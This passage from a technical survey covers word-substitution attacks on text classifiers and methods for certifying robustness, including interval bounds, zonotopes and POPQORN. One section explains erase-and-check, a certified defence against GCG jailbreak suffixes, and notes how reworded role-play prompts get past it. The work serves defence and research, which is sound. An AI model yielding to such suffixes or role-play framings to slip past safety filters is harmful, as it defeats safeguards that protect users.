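Two other attacks consider words in groups. Lei and colleagues' attack uses the size of the gradient to choose five words, tries combinations of substitutes for them, keeps the best and repeats. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes a much weaker attacker who sees only the predicted class. It searches for a small group of words that keeps the prediction stable while the rest of the text varies at random. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great", then adds "character" because "great" alone does not keep the prediction stable enough. It then replaces the words in the group with near-synonyms.

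Liang and colleagues attribute part of their attack's success to how it handles interactions between words. When they replaced the chosen group of words with a random one, success against an LSTM fell from 50.6% to 46.0% on film reviews and from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp reviews. Choosing the words therefore helps, although random groups did nearly as well. The test does not show how much of the benefit comes from judging words together rather than individually.

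### When each further change gains less

Changing the best word first, then the next best, works well if each change gains less when others are already in place. Let $F(S)$ be the highest score that the attacker can give the target class by changing only positions in the set $S$. This function is submodular if, for any set $S$ inside a larger set $U$ and any position $s$ outside $U$,

$$F(S\cup\{s\})-F(S)\ \geq\ F(U\cup\{s\})-F(U).$$

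In other words, adding a new position to the smaller set gains at least as much as adding it to the larger one. Lei and colleagues apply the standard result that, for such functions, choosing positions greedily, one at a time, achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest gain possible with the same number of changes.

Submodularity would also make one-position results much more useful for certificates, because the joint gain from several changes could never exceed the sum of their individual gains. A verifier could then bound the effect of each change alone on the clean input, add the $k$ largest bounds and compare the total with the margin.

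Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Its weights on the old state and on the output must be positive, and its activation function must never decrease or get steeper. These conditions exclude most networks in use. Tanh gets steeper as its input rises towards zero, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gets steeper at zero. The LSTM they attacked in their experiments did not meet the conditions either, because it had 512 hidden units and gates.

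The theorem does not rule out the compounding in the toy example, because it covers attackers who raise the hidden state and that attacker lowered it. The network otherwise appears to satisfy the conditions. Its state is a single number, its weights are positive, and its inputs to tanh on that review never fall below zero, so they stay where the curve only flattens. The same network has increasing returns when the attacker lowers the score and diminishing returns when the attacker raises it. If we start from "one of the better movies ever delivered" and reverse each swap alone, the score rises by that swap's worst-context drop in the earlier table. These gains total 0.510, but reversing all three swaps together gains only 0.400.

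Their other network is convolutional. Each filter detects some pattern of words, and the network keeps only the filter's strongest response anywhere in the text. The windows of text that the filters cover must not overlap, every filter must contribute positively to the target class, and no substitute may lower any filter's response.

These conditions are not quite enough. Suppose that three filters have weights of 1, 1 and 1.5 for the target class, and all output 0 on the clean text. Word A has two substitutes: one raises the first two filters to 1, and the other raises only the third to 1. Word B's substitute raises only the first filter to 1, and word C's raises only the second. If only A can change, the best score is 2, and letting C change too raises it to 2.5, a gain of 0.5. If A and B can change, the best score is 2.5, and letting C change too raises it to 3.5, a gain of 1. Adding C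 raises the score more in the second case because B and C can raise the first two filters, so A can be used to raise the third.

The proof by Lei and colleagues wrongly replaces the difference between two maxima with the maximum of the differences. Their result still holds if each word has only one substitute. The result for recurrent networks also holds with several substitutes, because when the state is a single number, the best substitute for a word is always the one that increases the state most.

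### How many words successful attacks change

How many changes an attack needs in practice depends on the classifier, the allowed substitutes and how hard the attacker searches. Lei and colleagues held the convolutional classifier and the substitutes fixed and raised the limit on changed words from 5% to 20%. The table gives the success rate at each limit for three search methods.

| Texts | Gradient only | One word at a time | Five words at a time |
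|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.9% → 12.8% | 26.2% → 28.4% | 39.7% → 45.4% |
| Emails | 0.9% → 3.4% | 5.1% → 24.9% | 12.9% → 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 4.2% → 9.1% | 12.7% → 45.0% | 20.7% → 55.9% |

Raising the limit on changed words helped every search, but by very different amounts. The one-word search gained hardly anything on news but succeeded almost five times as often on emails. Such a jump doesn't prove that the changes compound, because the success rate is the share of texts whose margin has crossed zero, and many texts can cross at about the same number of changes even if the drops in margin merely add.

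The advantage of the five-word search is not clear evidence of interaction either. The classifier had random noise switched on during the attack, and Lei and colleagues point out that the effect of a single word was hard to distinguish from this noise.

In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted how many successful attacks on BERT, a widely used transformer, changed just one word. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its successes that changed one word gives the one-word columns below.

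| Attack | News, any number of words | News, one word | Film reviews, any number of words | Film reviews, one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 19.3% | 6.9% | 41.3% | 27.5% |
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 11.1% | 72.4% | 35.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 32.6% | 90.0% | 59.6% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 82.7% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Most of TextFooler's successful attacks on news texts changed at least two words. Xu and colleagues' own attack, SP-Attack, never changes more than one word and matches or beats most of the others. At every position, it tries 50 words known to flip many predictions, rather than synonyms, and keeps results that a sentence-similarity model rates as close to the original. Human judges found that the original label still fitted 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered film reviews. An attacker with many substitutes to choose from at each position may therefore need to change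 only one word, so results for a small number of allowed changes mean little unless we also know which substitutes the attacker may use.

More recent attacks succeed with few changes on short texts. Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text and reported the success rate and the average share of words changed. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are language models, and "prompted" means the model had no training on the task.

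| Classifier | Film reviews: success | Film reviews: words changed | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50.6% | 5.1% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| BERT | 47.5% | 5.9% | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 62.2% | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), prompted | 44.1% | 6.4% | 16.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5, trained on the task | 32.1% | 6.4% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

Five or six per cent of a film review in this dataset is one or two words. The share of text changed is low partly because the attack skips candidates that change too much of it.

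Changing a small share of a long text can still mean changing many words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a success rate of 97.16% across all its tasks. Successful attacks on its longest texts, at 1,972 words, changed 4.8% of the words, or about 95. An older attack, *TextDecepter* (2020), fooled film-review classifiers more than half the time by changing fewer than 7 of about 215 words.

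Attacks that change more words tend to do more damage, but they usually search more as well. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026), a genetic algorithm cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.83% to 5.82%, while the existing attacks BAE and A2T left it at 27.58% and 44.28%. The genetic algorithm typically changed almost twice as many words as either of them. It also made almost twice as many queries as BAE and at least six times as many as A2T, so its success may be due as much to the extra searching as to the extra words.

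More searching can also reduce the number of words an attack changes. *LBA* (2026) reports that HQA-Attack, an existing attack, changed 25.15% of the words on one dataset when attacking BERT under a tight query limit, and 16.23% under a moderate one. The number of words a successful attack changes is therefore only an upper bound on the number it needed to change.

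## How fast the set of possible altered inputs grows

An attack can stop at the first altered text that fools the classifier, but a certificate has to cover every altered text that the threat model allows. If the attacker can only swap words, there are finitely many of these texts, and a verifier could get an exact answer by running the classifier on each one. This is practical only if there are few enough texts to check in a reasonable time.

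### Counting word swaps

Suppose a text has $T$ positions and each word has $m$ substitutes. To change exactly $j$ words, the attacker chooses the $j$ positions, in $\binom{T}{j}$ ways, and then a substitute for each, in $m^j$ ways. A budget of $k$ allows any $j$ from 0 to $k$, so the number of possible inputs is

$$N(k)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{T}{j}\,m^{j}.$$

The $j=0$ term counts the clean input. When $k=T$, the sum equals $(m+1)^T$ by the binomial theorem. Counting directly gives the same result, because each of the $T$ positions can independently hold its clean word or one of $m$ substitutes.

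The table uses $m=8$, the longest list of substitutes that Jia and colleagues allow.

| Budget $k$ | Inputs, 20-word text | Inputs, 40-word text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 321 |
| 2 | 12,321 | 50,241 |
| 3 | 596,001 | 5,108,801 |
| All positions | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10³⁸ |

Doubling the length of the text multiplies the count by roughly $2^k$ under a small fixed budget of $k$ changes, and squares it if the number of changes is unlimited. A program that classified a million texts per second would take 0.6 seconds to classify every altered version of the 20-word text with a budget of three, but about 385,000 years if all positions could change.

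In practice, some words have more substitutes than others. If the word at position $t$ has $m_t$ substitutes, the all-position count is the product of $m_t+1$ over all positions, so a word without substitutes contributes a factor of 1. In the toy review "one of the best films ever made", three words had one substitute each, which gives $2^3 = 8$ inputs.

Most members of the all-position set are heavily altered. A random member for the 20-word text has about 18 changed words on average, and the chance that it has three or fewer is about 1 in 20 trillion. Random trials from this set therefore provide almost no information about an attacker who changes only a few words.

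The counts are far larger when the attacker can write anything. *Snare* (2026), a paper on attacks that append nonsense text to a harmful request, puts the number of possible 20-token suffixes above 10¹⁰⁰ (a token is a word or a piece of a word), which means more than 100,000 choices at each position.

### Embedding shifts and dimension

An attacker who shifts embeddings has infinitely many inputs to choose from even at a single position, but Zhang and colleagues still compare the one-position and all-position sets by counting their members. They write that, "roughly speaking", the one-position set has as many members as the sum of the sizes of the sets $S^{(t)}$, and the all-position set has as many as their product. They use this difference to explain why models trained with one-position methods have such low certified accuracy when every position may shift.

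For word swaps, the comparison is nearly right. The sum gives 180 for the 20-word text instead of 161 because it counts the clean input once for each position. For shifts, the sum and the product are both infinite, and the two sets have the same cardinality.

The main difference is in dimension. If each embedding has $D$ numbers, an attacker can vary $D$ numbers by changing one position and $TD$ by changing all $T$ positions. The LSTMs of Zhang and colleagues used embeddings of 50 numbers. For a 20-word text, changing every position gives a 1,000-dimensional box with volume $(2\varepsilon)^{1000}$. Their one-position set consists of twenty 50-dimensional boxes inside it. Each small box has no width in 950 of the 1,000 directions, so it has zero volume in the large box, just as a line drawn in a square has no area. The twenty together also have zero volume.

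Volume is a crude measure, however. A budget of $k$ gives $\binom{T}{k}$ boxes of dimension $kD$, and their total volume is zero for every $k$ below $T$. By this measure, the set of possible inputs is no larger for an attacker who can shift 19 of the 20 words than for one who can shift a single word. A set with zero volume can also contain many adversarial examples.

### When the worst case is easy to find

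A huge set is easy to search if one calculation can rule out many of its members. The simplest case is an additive margin,

$$M(X)=M(X_c)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\!\left(x^{(t)}\right),$$

where $r_t$ is the drop caused by the word at position $t$ and is zero for the clean word. The worst input has the most damaging word at every position. To find it, the verifier runs the classifier once on the clean text and once on each of the 160 single swaps, and then picks the largest drop at each position. These 161 runs settle the question for all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ inputs.

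The same reasoning works for shifts when the margin is linear in the embeddings. The worst shift moves each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the margin, so the signs of 1,000 coefficients are enough to find the worst of the box's $2^{1000}$ corners. The largest possible drop in the margin grows only in proportion to the length of the text, even though the number of corners grows exponentially.

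Only some interactions between words remove this shortcut. In the toy network, the effect of one swap depends on the others, but the hidden state always rises when either the current embedding or the previous state rises. The lowest available embedding at every position therefore gives the lowest final state, so the verifier can still choose one word at a time.

Verification is also manageable when the margin is a sum of terms that each depend on two neighbouring words. A verifier can process the text from left to right and keep, for each of the nine possible words at the current position, the lowest total over all choices of earlier words. Each step compares 9 × 9 = 81 pairs, so a 20-word text takes 19 steps and 1,539 comparisons.

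Neither method works for a typical recurrent network, whose hidden state might hold 32 numbers. A swap can raise some of them and lower others, and later words determine which of these changes matter. There is no way to identify the worst state so far, so the verifier has to keep them all, and the count of states can grow ninefold with every word.

Trained transformers also have interactions that an additive formula would miss. *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (2021) gives an example from an attack on BERT with film reviews, in which one extra substitution raised the attack's objective by 0.0024 when added to a small set of changes, but by 0.0281 when added to a larger set containing the small one. The larger set also scored lower than the smaller one before the substitution, so some of its extra changes had weakened the attack. *Efficient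 Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) also reports that diminishing returns can fail for BERT on film reviews. These single examples disprove a general rule of diminishing returns but don't show how often it fails.

### Why exact verification is hard in general

The proof by Lei and colleagues that choosing the best swaps is NP-hard covers even some convex classifiers, whose scores are bowl-shaped functions of the input. A small invented classifier shows how that can happen. Four words have one substitute each, and the four swaps add 3, 5, 9 and 14 to a total $s$ that starts at 0. The margin is

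$$M=(s-17)^2-\tfrac12.$$

The margin is negative only when $s$ is exactly 17. Any one swap leaves the margin at 8.5 or more, but swapping the first and fourth words flips the prediction, and so does swapping the first three. To certify such a classifier, a verifier must show that no selection of the numbers adds up to the target, which is the subset-sum problem. The effects of the swaps add until the final squaring, but that one step is enough to make the problem hard. It is hard only when the numbers have many digits, because with short numbers the verifier can list every total that the swaps can reach.

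For neural networks, the corresponding question is reachability, which is whether any input that meets a given condition produces an output that meets another. Exact verification is an example, where the input condition is that every embedding stays within its limits and the output condition is that the margin is negative. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with just one layer and for simple conditions. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the case.

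Earlier proofs reached the same conclusion but contained mistakes. They translated 3SAT, the problem of setting each variable to true or false so that all of a set of logical conditions hold, into a network. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a network's inputs are real numbers, so the network could produce the required output from values that represent neither true nor false.

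A verifier can check all one-position swaps exactly in 161 runs, and exact checking becomes difficult when the attacker can swap words at more positions. Shifts are harder to verify even at one position, because shifting a single embedding of 50 numbers poses a reachability problem in 50 dimensions. Restricting the attacker to one word therefore doesn't make exact verification easy for shifts, and the methods of Ko and colleagues and Du and colleagues compute bounds even in that case.

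NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. But in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe exact verification as difficult to scale for modern architectures.

### Erase-and-check

Some defences use enumeration anyway. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check to detect harmful prompts that an attacker has disguised with extra tokens. One such attack, GCG, searches for a string of apparently meaningless tokens that gets a language model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker adds positions to the input and leaves the original tokens unchanged.

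Erase-and-check uses a safety filter, a program that labels a text harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt and on every version of the prompt with up to $d$ tokens deleted. If the filter labels any of these texts harmful, the defence labels the prompt harmful.

If the attacker added no more than $d$ tokens, one of the deletions removes exactly those tokens and leaves the original prompt $P$. A filter that flags $P$ on its own will therefore flag it again here. For a filter whose answers are partly random, Kumar and colleagues state the guarantee as an average over harmful prompts:

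$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)\right]\ \geq\ \mathbb{E}\left[\text{filter}(P)\right]\qquad\text{for every added string } \alpha \text{ of at most } d \text{ tokens.}$$

Each output is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". The certified accuracy on harmful prompts is therefore at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on them, and measuring it requires no attacks.

The defence enumerates possible deletions, which are far fewer than the attacker's possible additions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.3 × 10¹³ ways to append three tokens, but deleting the last three tokens undoes any of them. The number of deletions depends on where the additions may be, and Kumar and colleagues distinguish three modes. The table gives the number of texts the filter must check for a prompt of 100 tokens, including any additions.

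| Mode | Where the attacker adds tokens | Up to 3 added | Up to 6 added | Up to 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | At the end | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| Insertion | In one block anywhere | 298 | 586 | 1,811 |
| Infusion | At any positions | 166,751 | 1.3 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The infusion row uses the counting formula with $T=100$ and $m=1$, because the defence either keeps or deletes each token. Deleting tokens removes the factor for the attacker's choice of words, but the factor for the choice of positions is large enough on its own to make enumeration impractical.

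In 2023, Kumar and colleagues tested two models as filters. They prompted Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, to judge whether a request was harmful, and trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, for the same task. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts and DistilBERT flagged all 120 it was tested on, so these were also the certified accuracies in every mode. These figures mean little without the results on safe prompts, because a filter that labelled everything harmful would also have a certified accuracy of 100%. In suffix mode, the defence passed more than 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT.

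In infusion mode, the running time grew steeply even though the safe prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. With the faster filter, DistilBERT, the results were:

| Most tokens erased | Safe prompts passed | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

A 14-token prompt with up to four deletions requires 1,471 checks, which works out at about 3 milliseconds each. At that rate, a 100-token prompt would take about nine minutes for three added tokens and a month and a half for six. These rough estimates are probably low, because longer texts take longer to check.

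More checks also create more chances for false alarms, since a single wrong flag rejects a safe prompt. If the errors were independent, passing 98% of safe prompts after 166,751 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about one in eight million per check. The errors are far from independent, however, because the remainders overlap heavily. Kumar and colleagues also trained DistilBERT on safe prompts with tokens missing, and they credit this for its steadier results. Llama 2 had no such training, and it passed fewer safe prompts as the number of deletions grew.

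However, Kumar and colleagues show that erase-and-check, which needs only one flag, certifies $d$ added tokens, while a majority vote over the same suffix deletions can certify at most $d/2$.

A faster version of the defence checks a random 30% of the suffix deletions. When the DistilBERT filter checked no deletions, GCG needed 12 added tokens to get every harmful prompt past it. With the random selection, the defence caught more than 90% of the attacks. The selection included the original prompt only about 30% of the time, so the filter must often have flagged other remainders that resembled it. The faster version is useful in practice, but it loses the guarantee, which depends on checking the original prompt.

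Even the full guarantee covers only added tokens. If the attacker replaces a word of the original prompt, deleting tokens cannot restore it. Deletion also cannot recover the original wording of a harmful request that the attacker has reworded as fluent role-play. In tests on open-weight models, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (*Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026) confirmed that erase-and-check's guarantee does not help against such prompts.

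*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) calls erase-and-check a "heuristic defense" and reports that GCG succeeded against it 12.4% of the time. The label fits the random version but is wrong for the full procedure, which has a proof. The success rate does not contradict the proof, because an attack can succeed if the filter misses the original prompt or if the attacker adds more than $d$ tokens.

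Later certification methods avoid enumeration by sampling random alterations of the prompt. Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector built on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. They certified a detector built on Llama 3 against an average of 6.41 changed tokens when the changes were confined to a suffix. Both figures are for replaced tokens, whereas erase-and-check's limit $d$ is for added tokens.

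## Bounding the output when every position may change

A verifier can cover a set of altered inputs without listing them. It starts with a region that contains every allowed embedding and computes a region that contains every hidden state these embeddings can produce. It repeats this at each position until it has a region for the class scores. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in that last region, the verifier has certified the prediction for the whole set. The amount of computation depends on the length of the text and the size of the network, not on the number of altered inputs. However, the regions can be loose, meaning they also contain values that no allowed input produces, so the verifier may fail to certify a prediction that is robust.

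### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps a separate range for every number in the network. Consider a network with one hidden unit and the update

$$h^{(t)}=\tanh\left(0.9\,h^{(t-1)}+x^{(t)}\right).$$

The clean input is 0 at every position, so the clean hidden state is always 0, and the attacker may move each input by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$. At the first position, the argument of tanh lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Since tanh is increasing, the verifier can apply it to the two endpoints to bound the hidden state between −0.0997 and 0.0997. At the second position, the verifier multiplies this range by 0.9, adds the new input's range of ±0.1 and applies tanh again. All the ranges are symmetric around 0, so the table gives only their half-widths.

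| Position | Only the first input may change: before tanh | After tanh | All inputs may change: before tanh | After tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0997 | 0.1000 | 0.0997 |
| 2 | 0.0897 | 0.0895 | 0.1897 | 0.1875 |
| 3 | 0.0805 | 0.0803 | 0.2687 | 0.2624 |

After three steps, the half-width is about 0.080 if only the first input can change and 0.262 if all three can. Both figures are exact for this network, because an attacker who raises every permitted input by 0.1 reaches the top of the range. The difference between them therefore comes from real drift in the hidden state, not from a loose bound.

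Intervals become loose when a network has several units. To bound a weighted sum, the verifier multiplies the half-width of each unit's interval by the absolute value of its weight and adds the results. This assumes that all the units can reach their most damaging values at once, even when their dependence on the same input makes that impossible.

### Keeping track of shared causes

The simplest example is $x-x$, which is always 0, where $x$ lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated, so it computes a lower bound of $-1-1=-2$ and an upper bound of $1-(-1)=2$.

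In a recurrent network, this error can compound. Consider a network with two hidden units and no tanh, where each step replaces the pair $(a,b)$ with $(0.6a+0.6b,\ -0.6a+0.6b)$. Each step rotates the pair by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by about 15%. If a change to the first input can put each unit anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, and later inputs stay the same, interval arithmetic multiplies the half-width by 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 at every step. After ten more steps, its bound has grown to 0.62, while the true half-width has shrunk to 0.019.

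A zonotope avoids this by recording which numbers share a cause. Zhang and colleagues define it as a centre plus a sum of error terms,

$$Z=\alpha_0+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,\eta_i,\qquad \eta_i\in[-1,1].$$

Each $\alpha_i$ is a vector with one entry for every number that the zonotope describes, and each $\eta_i$ is an unknown that all those numbers share. The range of each number is its entry in $\alpha_0$, plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its entries in the other vectors. In the subtraction example, $x$ is $\eta_1$, so $x-x$ is $\eta_1-\eta_1$, which is 0. Multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant do not loosen the bounds, because the verifier applies the matrix to every $\alpha_i$ and the shared unknowns stay the same. A zonotope therefore gives the correct 0.019 in the rotation example.

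The verifier describes the all-position set using a separate unknown for each coordinate of each embedding, so a 20-word text with 50 coordinates per embedding starts with 1,000 unknowns.

### Fitting straight lines around tanh

A zonotope cannot follow a curve, so the verifier has to relax tanh. In the relaxation that Zhang and colleagues take over from Cert-RNN, it first computes the range $[l,u]$ of the number entering tanh. It then encloses the curve between two parallel lines, $y=kx+c$ above and $y=kx+d$ below, with slope

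$$k=\frac{\tanh(u)-\tanh(l)}{u-l}.$$

The output zonotope is $k$ times the input zonotope, shifted by $(c+d)/2$, plus a new error term of size $(c-d)/2$ that covers the gap between the lines. Each such term has its own unknown, so a network with 32 hidden units gains 32 unknowns at every position.

Zhang and colleagues use tanh on $[0,1]$ and $[0,2]$ to show the effect of a wider input range. Working out the bounding lines gives a vertical gap between them of 0.08 on the first range and 0.28 on the second, so doubling the range more than triples the gap.

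In a recurrent network, this extra width carries into the next step, where the wider hidden state widens the range and moves the next pair of lines further apart. The one-unit network shows this clearly because intervals are exact there, so any extra width in the zonotope is looseness. The table gives half-widths for two radii when all inputs may change.

| Position | $\varepsilon=0.1$: exact | $\varepsilon=0.1$: zonotope | $\varepsilon=0.5$: exact | $\varepsilon=0.5$: zonotope |
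|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0997 | 0.0998 | 0.462 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 0.1884 | 0.724 | 0.799 |
| 3 | 0.2624 | 0.2657 | 0.818 | 0.964 |

The excess grows from 0.0001 to 0.003 over three steps at the smaller radius, and reaches 0.145, about 45 times as much, at five times that radius. Allowing more positions to change has a similar effect to raising the radius, because it also widens the ranges that enter tanh. This is the "precision issue" that Zhang and colleagues aimed to fix.

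### InterZono

The zonotope is worse than plain intervals in that table because its two lines extend past the curve at the ends of the range. If the input to tanh lies between −2 and 2, the zonotope's output range is ±1.25, although tanh always stays between −1 and 1. Intervals give ±0.96, which is exact, but they don't track which units depend on the same inputs.

RNN-Guard uses both. Its InterZono is the intersection of two zonotopes, a main domain that carries the relations between units and a support domain that trims the ranges. At each tanh, the verifier

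1. computes the range of every number in both domains and keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits;
2. uses this narrower range to choose the slope $k$, and passes the main domain through the parallel lines;
3. builds a new support domain, which is the box that intervals would give, from $\tanh(l)$ to $\tanh(u)$.

A matrix multiplication acts on both domains separately. In the one-unit network, InterZono's range matches the exact one at every step.

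Equation 5 of the preprint, which defines the new box, has $l$ and $u$ where it should have $\tanh(l)$ and $\tanh(u)$. This is probably a misprint, because the LSTM box a few lines later applies the activation functions to the endpoints. Taken literally, the formula would make the verifier unsound. For inputs from 1 to 2, tanh lies between 0.76 and 0.96, but the printed box would run from 1 to 2 and contain none of the true outputs.

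An LSTM also multiplies a gate $\sigma(x)$ by a content value $\tanh(y)$, where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues enclose this product between two planes and again add a box. Because the gate is always positive, the product is lowest when $y$ is lowest, so the verifier finds the box's lower limit by checking only the smallest and largest gate values at that $y$. It finds the upper limit the same way, using the highest $y$. For a gate between 0.2 and 0.9 and a content value between −0.5 and 0.8, the box runs from −0.45 to 0.72.

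Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a single activation, the intersection encloses tanh at least as tightly as either domain alone. Tighter enclosures early in a network do not always give a tighter bound at the end, because a different slope also changes how later errors combine, so InterZono's benefit has to be measured experimentally. The team compared it with a plain zonotope on LSTMs and GRUs with 32 or 64 hidden units, allowing every embedding to shift. The times are for the whole test set, about 4,800 film reviews or 38,000 Yelp reviews.

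| Reviews | Network | Certified accuracy, zonotope | Certified accuracy, InterZono | Seconds, zonotope | Seconds, InterZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | LSTM-32 | 6.80% | 14.81% | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| Film | LSTM-64 | 5.79% | 10.58% | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Film | GRU-32 | 17.38% | 17.83% | 73.5 | 73.6 |
| Film | GRU-64 | 17.14% | 18.18% | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| Yelp | LSTM-32 | 15.67% | 27.37% | 910 | 1,100 |
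| Yelp | LSTM-64 | 14.32% | 22.60% | 980 | 1,100 |
| Yelp | GRU-32 | 21.69% | 22.07% | 450 | 530 |
| Yelp | GRU-64 | 28.81% | 29.44% | 540 | 640 |

InterZono certified more reviews in every row, but the gain was large only for LSTMs. It more than doubled certified accuracy for the smaller LSTM on film reviews but added less than half a percentage point for the GRU of the same size. Zhang and colleagues explain that an LSTM has more variables and more nonlinear functions, so the box has more errors to reduce.

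They also prove that InterZono's running time grows at the same rate as a zonotope's. It can still be slower by a constant factor, and on Yelp it took 12% to 21% longer. The film-review times are a poor guide because they appear to contain a copying error. They are the same for LSTMs and GRUs, although LSTMs took about twice as long on Yelp, and each figure is within about 0.2 of the network's clean accuracy in per cent.

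The preprint does not state the radius for this comparison. The four Yelp networks have the same clean accuracies as networks that Zhang and colleagues trained with RNN-Guard. Those networks have much higher certified accuracy at the preprint's usual radius of 0.03, so the comparison probably used a larger radius. The table is good evidence about which verifier is tighter but weak evidence about how robust the networks are.

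### One term for each position

POPQORN, by Ko and colleagues, gives the same kind of guarantee but works backwards from a class score rather than carrying a region forward. It derives two linear functions of the embeddings that bound the score from above and below.

The verifier first computes a range for the input to each hidden unit at each position, working in reading order. Over that range, it bounds the unit's activation between an upper and a lower line, which need not be parallel. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden units at the last position. To bound it from above, the verifier replaces each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is linear in the last embedding and the previous hidden state. The verifier sets aside the embedding term and repeats the replacement for the previous hidden state,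 continuing back to the first position.

Applied to the margin, the procedure gives a lower bound of the form

$$M(X)\ \geq\ m_0-\varepsilon\sum_{t\in P}\lVert a_t\rVert_q.$$

Here $P$ is the set of positions that may change, $a_t$ is the vector of coefficients on the embedding at position $t$, and $m_0$ is the value of the linear bound at the clean input. The norm $\lVert a_t\rVert_q$ measures how much a shift of size 1 in that embedding can change the linear function. It is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients if the attacker may move every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, and the Euclidean length of $a_t$ if $\varepsilon$ limits the Euclidean distance.

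Each position that may change adds a term to the bound, equal to $\varepsilon$ times a norm, and this term is valid for any allowed values of the other positions. For the one-unit network with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the same parallel lines as before, the three positions add 0.078, 0.087 and 0.098 to the upper bound on the final state. The gaps between the lines add 0.003, which brings the total to 0.266, the same as the zonotope's bound.

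A verifier cannot get this sum from separate one-position runs. Each run fits its lines to the narrower ranges that a single change produces, and those lines may not enclose the curve when other positions also change. Allowing more positions to change therefore adds terms to the bound and forces the verifier to use looser lines.

### Splitting hidden units at chosen positions

Dividing a difficult range into two easier ones can tighten such a bound. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start from POPQORN's bounds with every position allowed to change. When these bounds fail to certify an input, the method looks for hidden units whose range before activation crosses zero.

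ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a range that stays on one side needs no relaxation. If the range runs from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, the tightest parallel bounding lines have a vertical gap of $-lu/(u-l)$. Splitting the range at zero produces two cases, $[l,0]$ and $[0,u]$, and the linear bounds are exact in both. Every allowed input falls into one of these cases, so the verifier can certify the original input if it certifies both.

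Lin and Hong illustrate this with assumed numbers for a network that reads two inputs, each of which may move by 0.05. Two units have ranges that cross zero, from −0.04 to 0.09 at position 1 and from −0.02 to 0.05 at position 2. With ReLU, the parallel lines for each unit would be about 0.028 apart at position 1 and 0.014 apart at position 2.

| Case | Lower bound, correct class | Upper bound, best rival | Certified? |
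|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 | no |
| First unit positive | 0.23 | 0.19 | yes |
| First unit negative | 0.27 | 0.17 | yes |

The verifier never has to split the second unit. Splitting the unit at position 1 helps more because its relaxation error passes through the recurrent step and widens the ranges at position 2.

The table also shows another source of looseness. The verifier compares a lower bound on one score with an upper bound on the other, as if both scores could reach these values for the same input. This is the same $x-x$ problem at the output. RNN-Guard reduces this looseness by bounding the difference between the scores directly.

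Splitting every unit whose range crosses zero would take far too much computation, since $d$ splits can produce $2^d$ cases. Lin and Hong rank the units with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each unit contributes to the score of the predicted class. Their program keeps the top five units, starts with the earliest position, and makes at most 31 refinements. After each split, it recomputes the ranges at all later positions.

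For tanh, splitting at zero makes the lines fit better but not exactly, and zero is often not the best place to split. Lin and Hong therefore add a slower rule that picks the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the lines. They use this rule for LSTMs.

The experiments used plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, which read images in 8 to 32 pieces or handwritten digits as 30 to 45 pen movements. For each of 50 inputs, the program raised the radius from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds first failed, then tried splitting at that radius. The table gives the number of inputs that splitting recovered, out of 50 tried in every setting shown except the top left one, where the program tried 43.

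| Input | Positions | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
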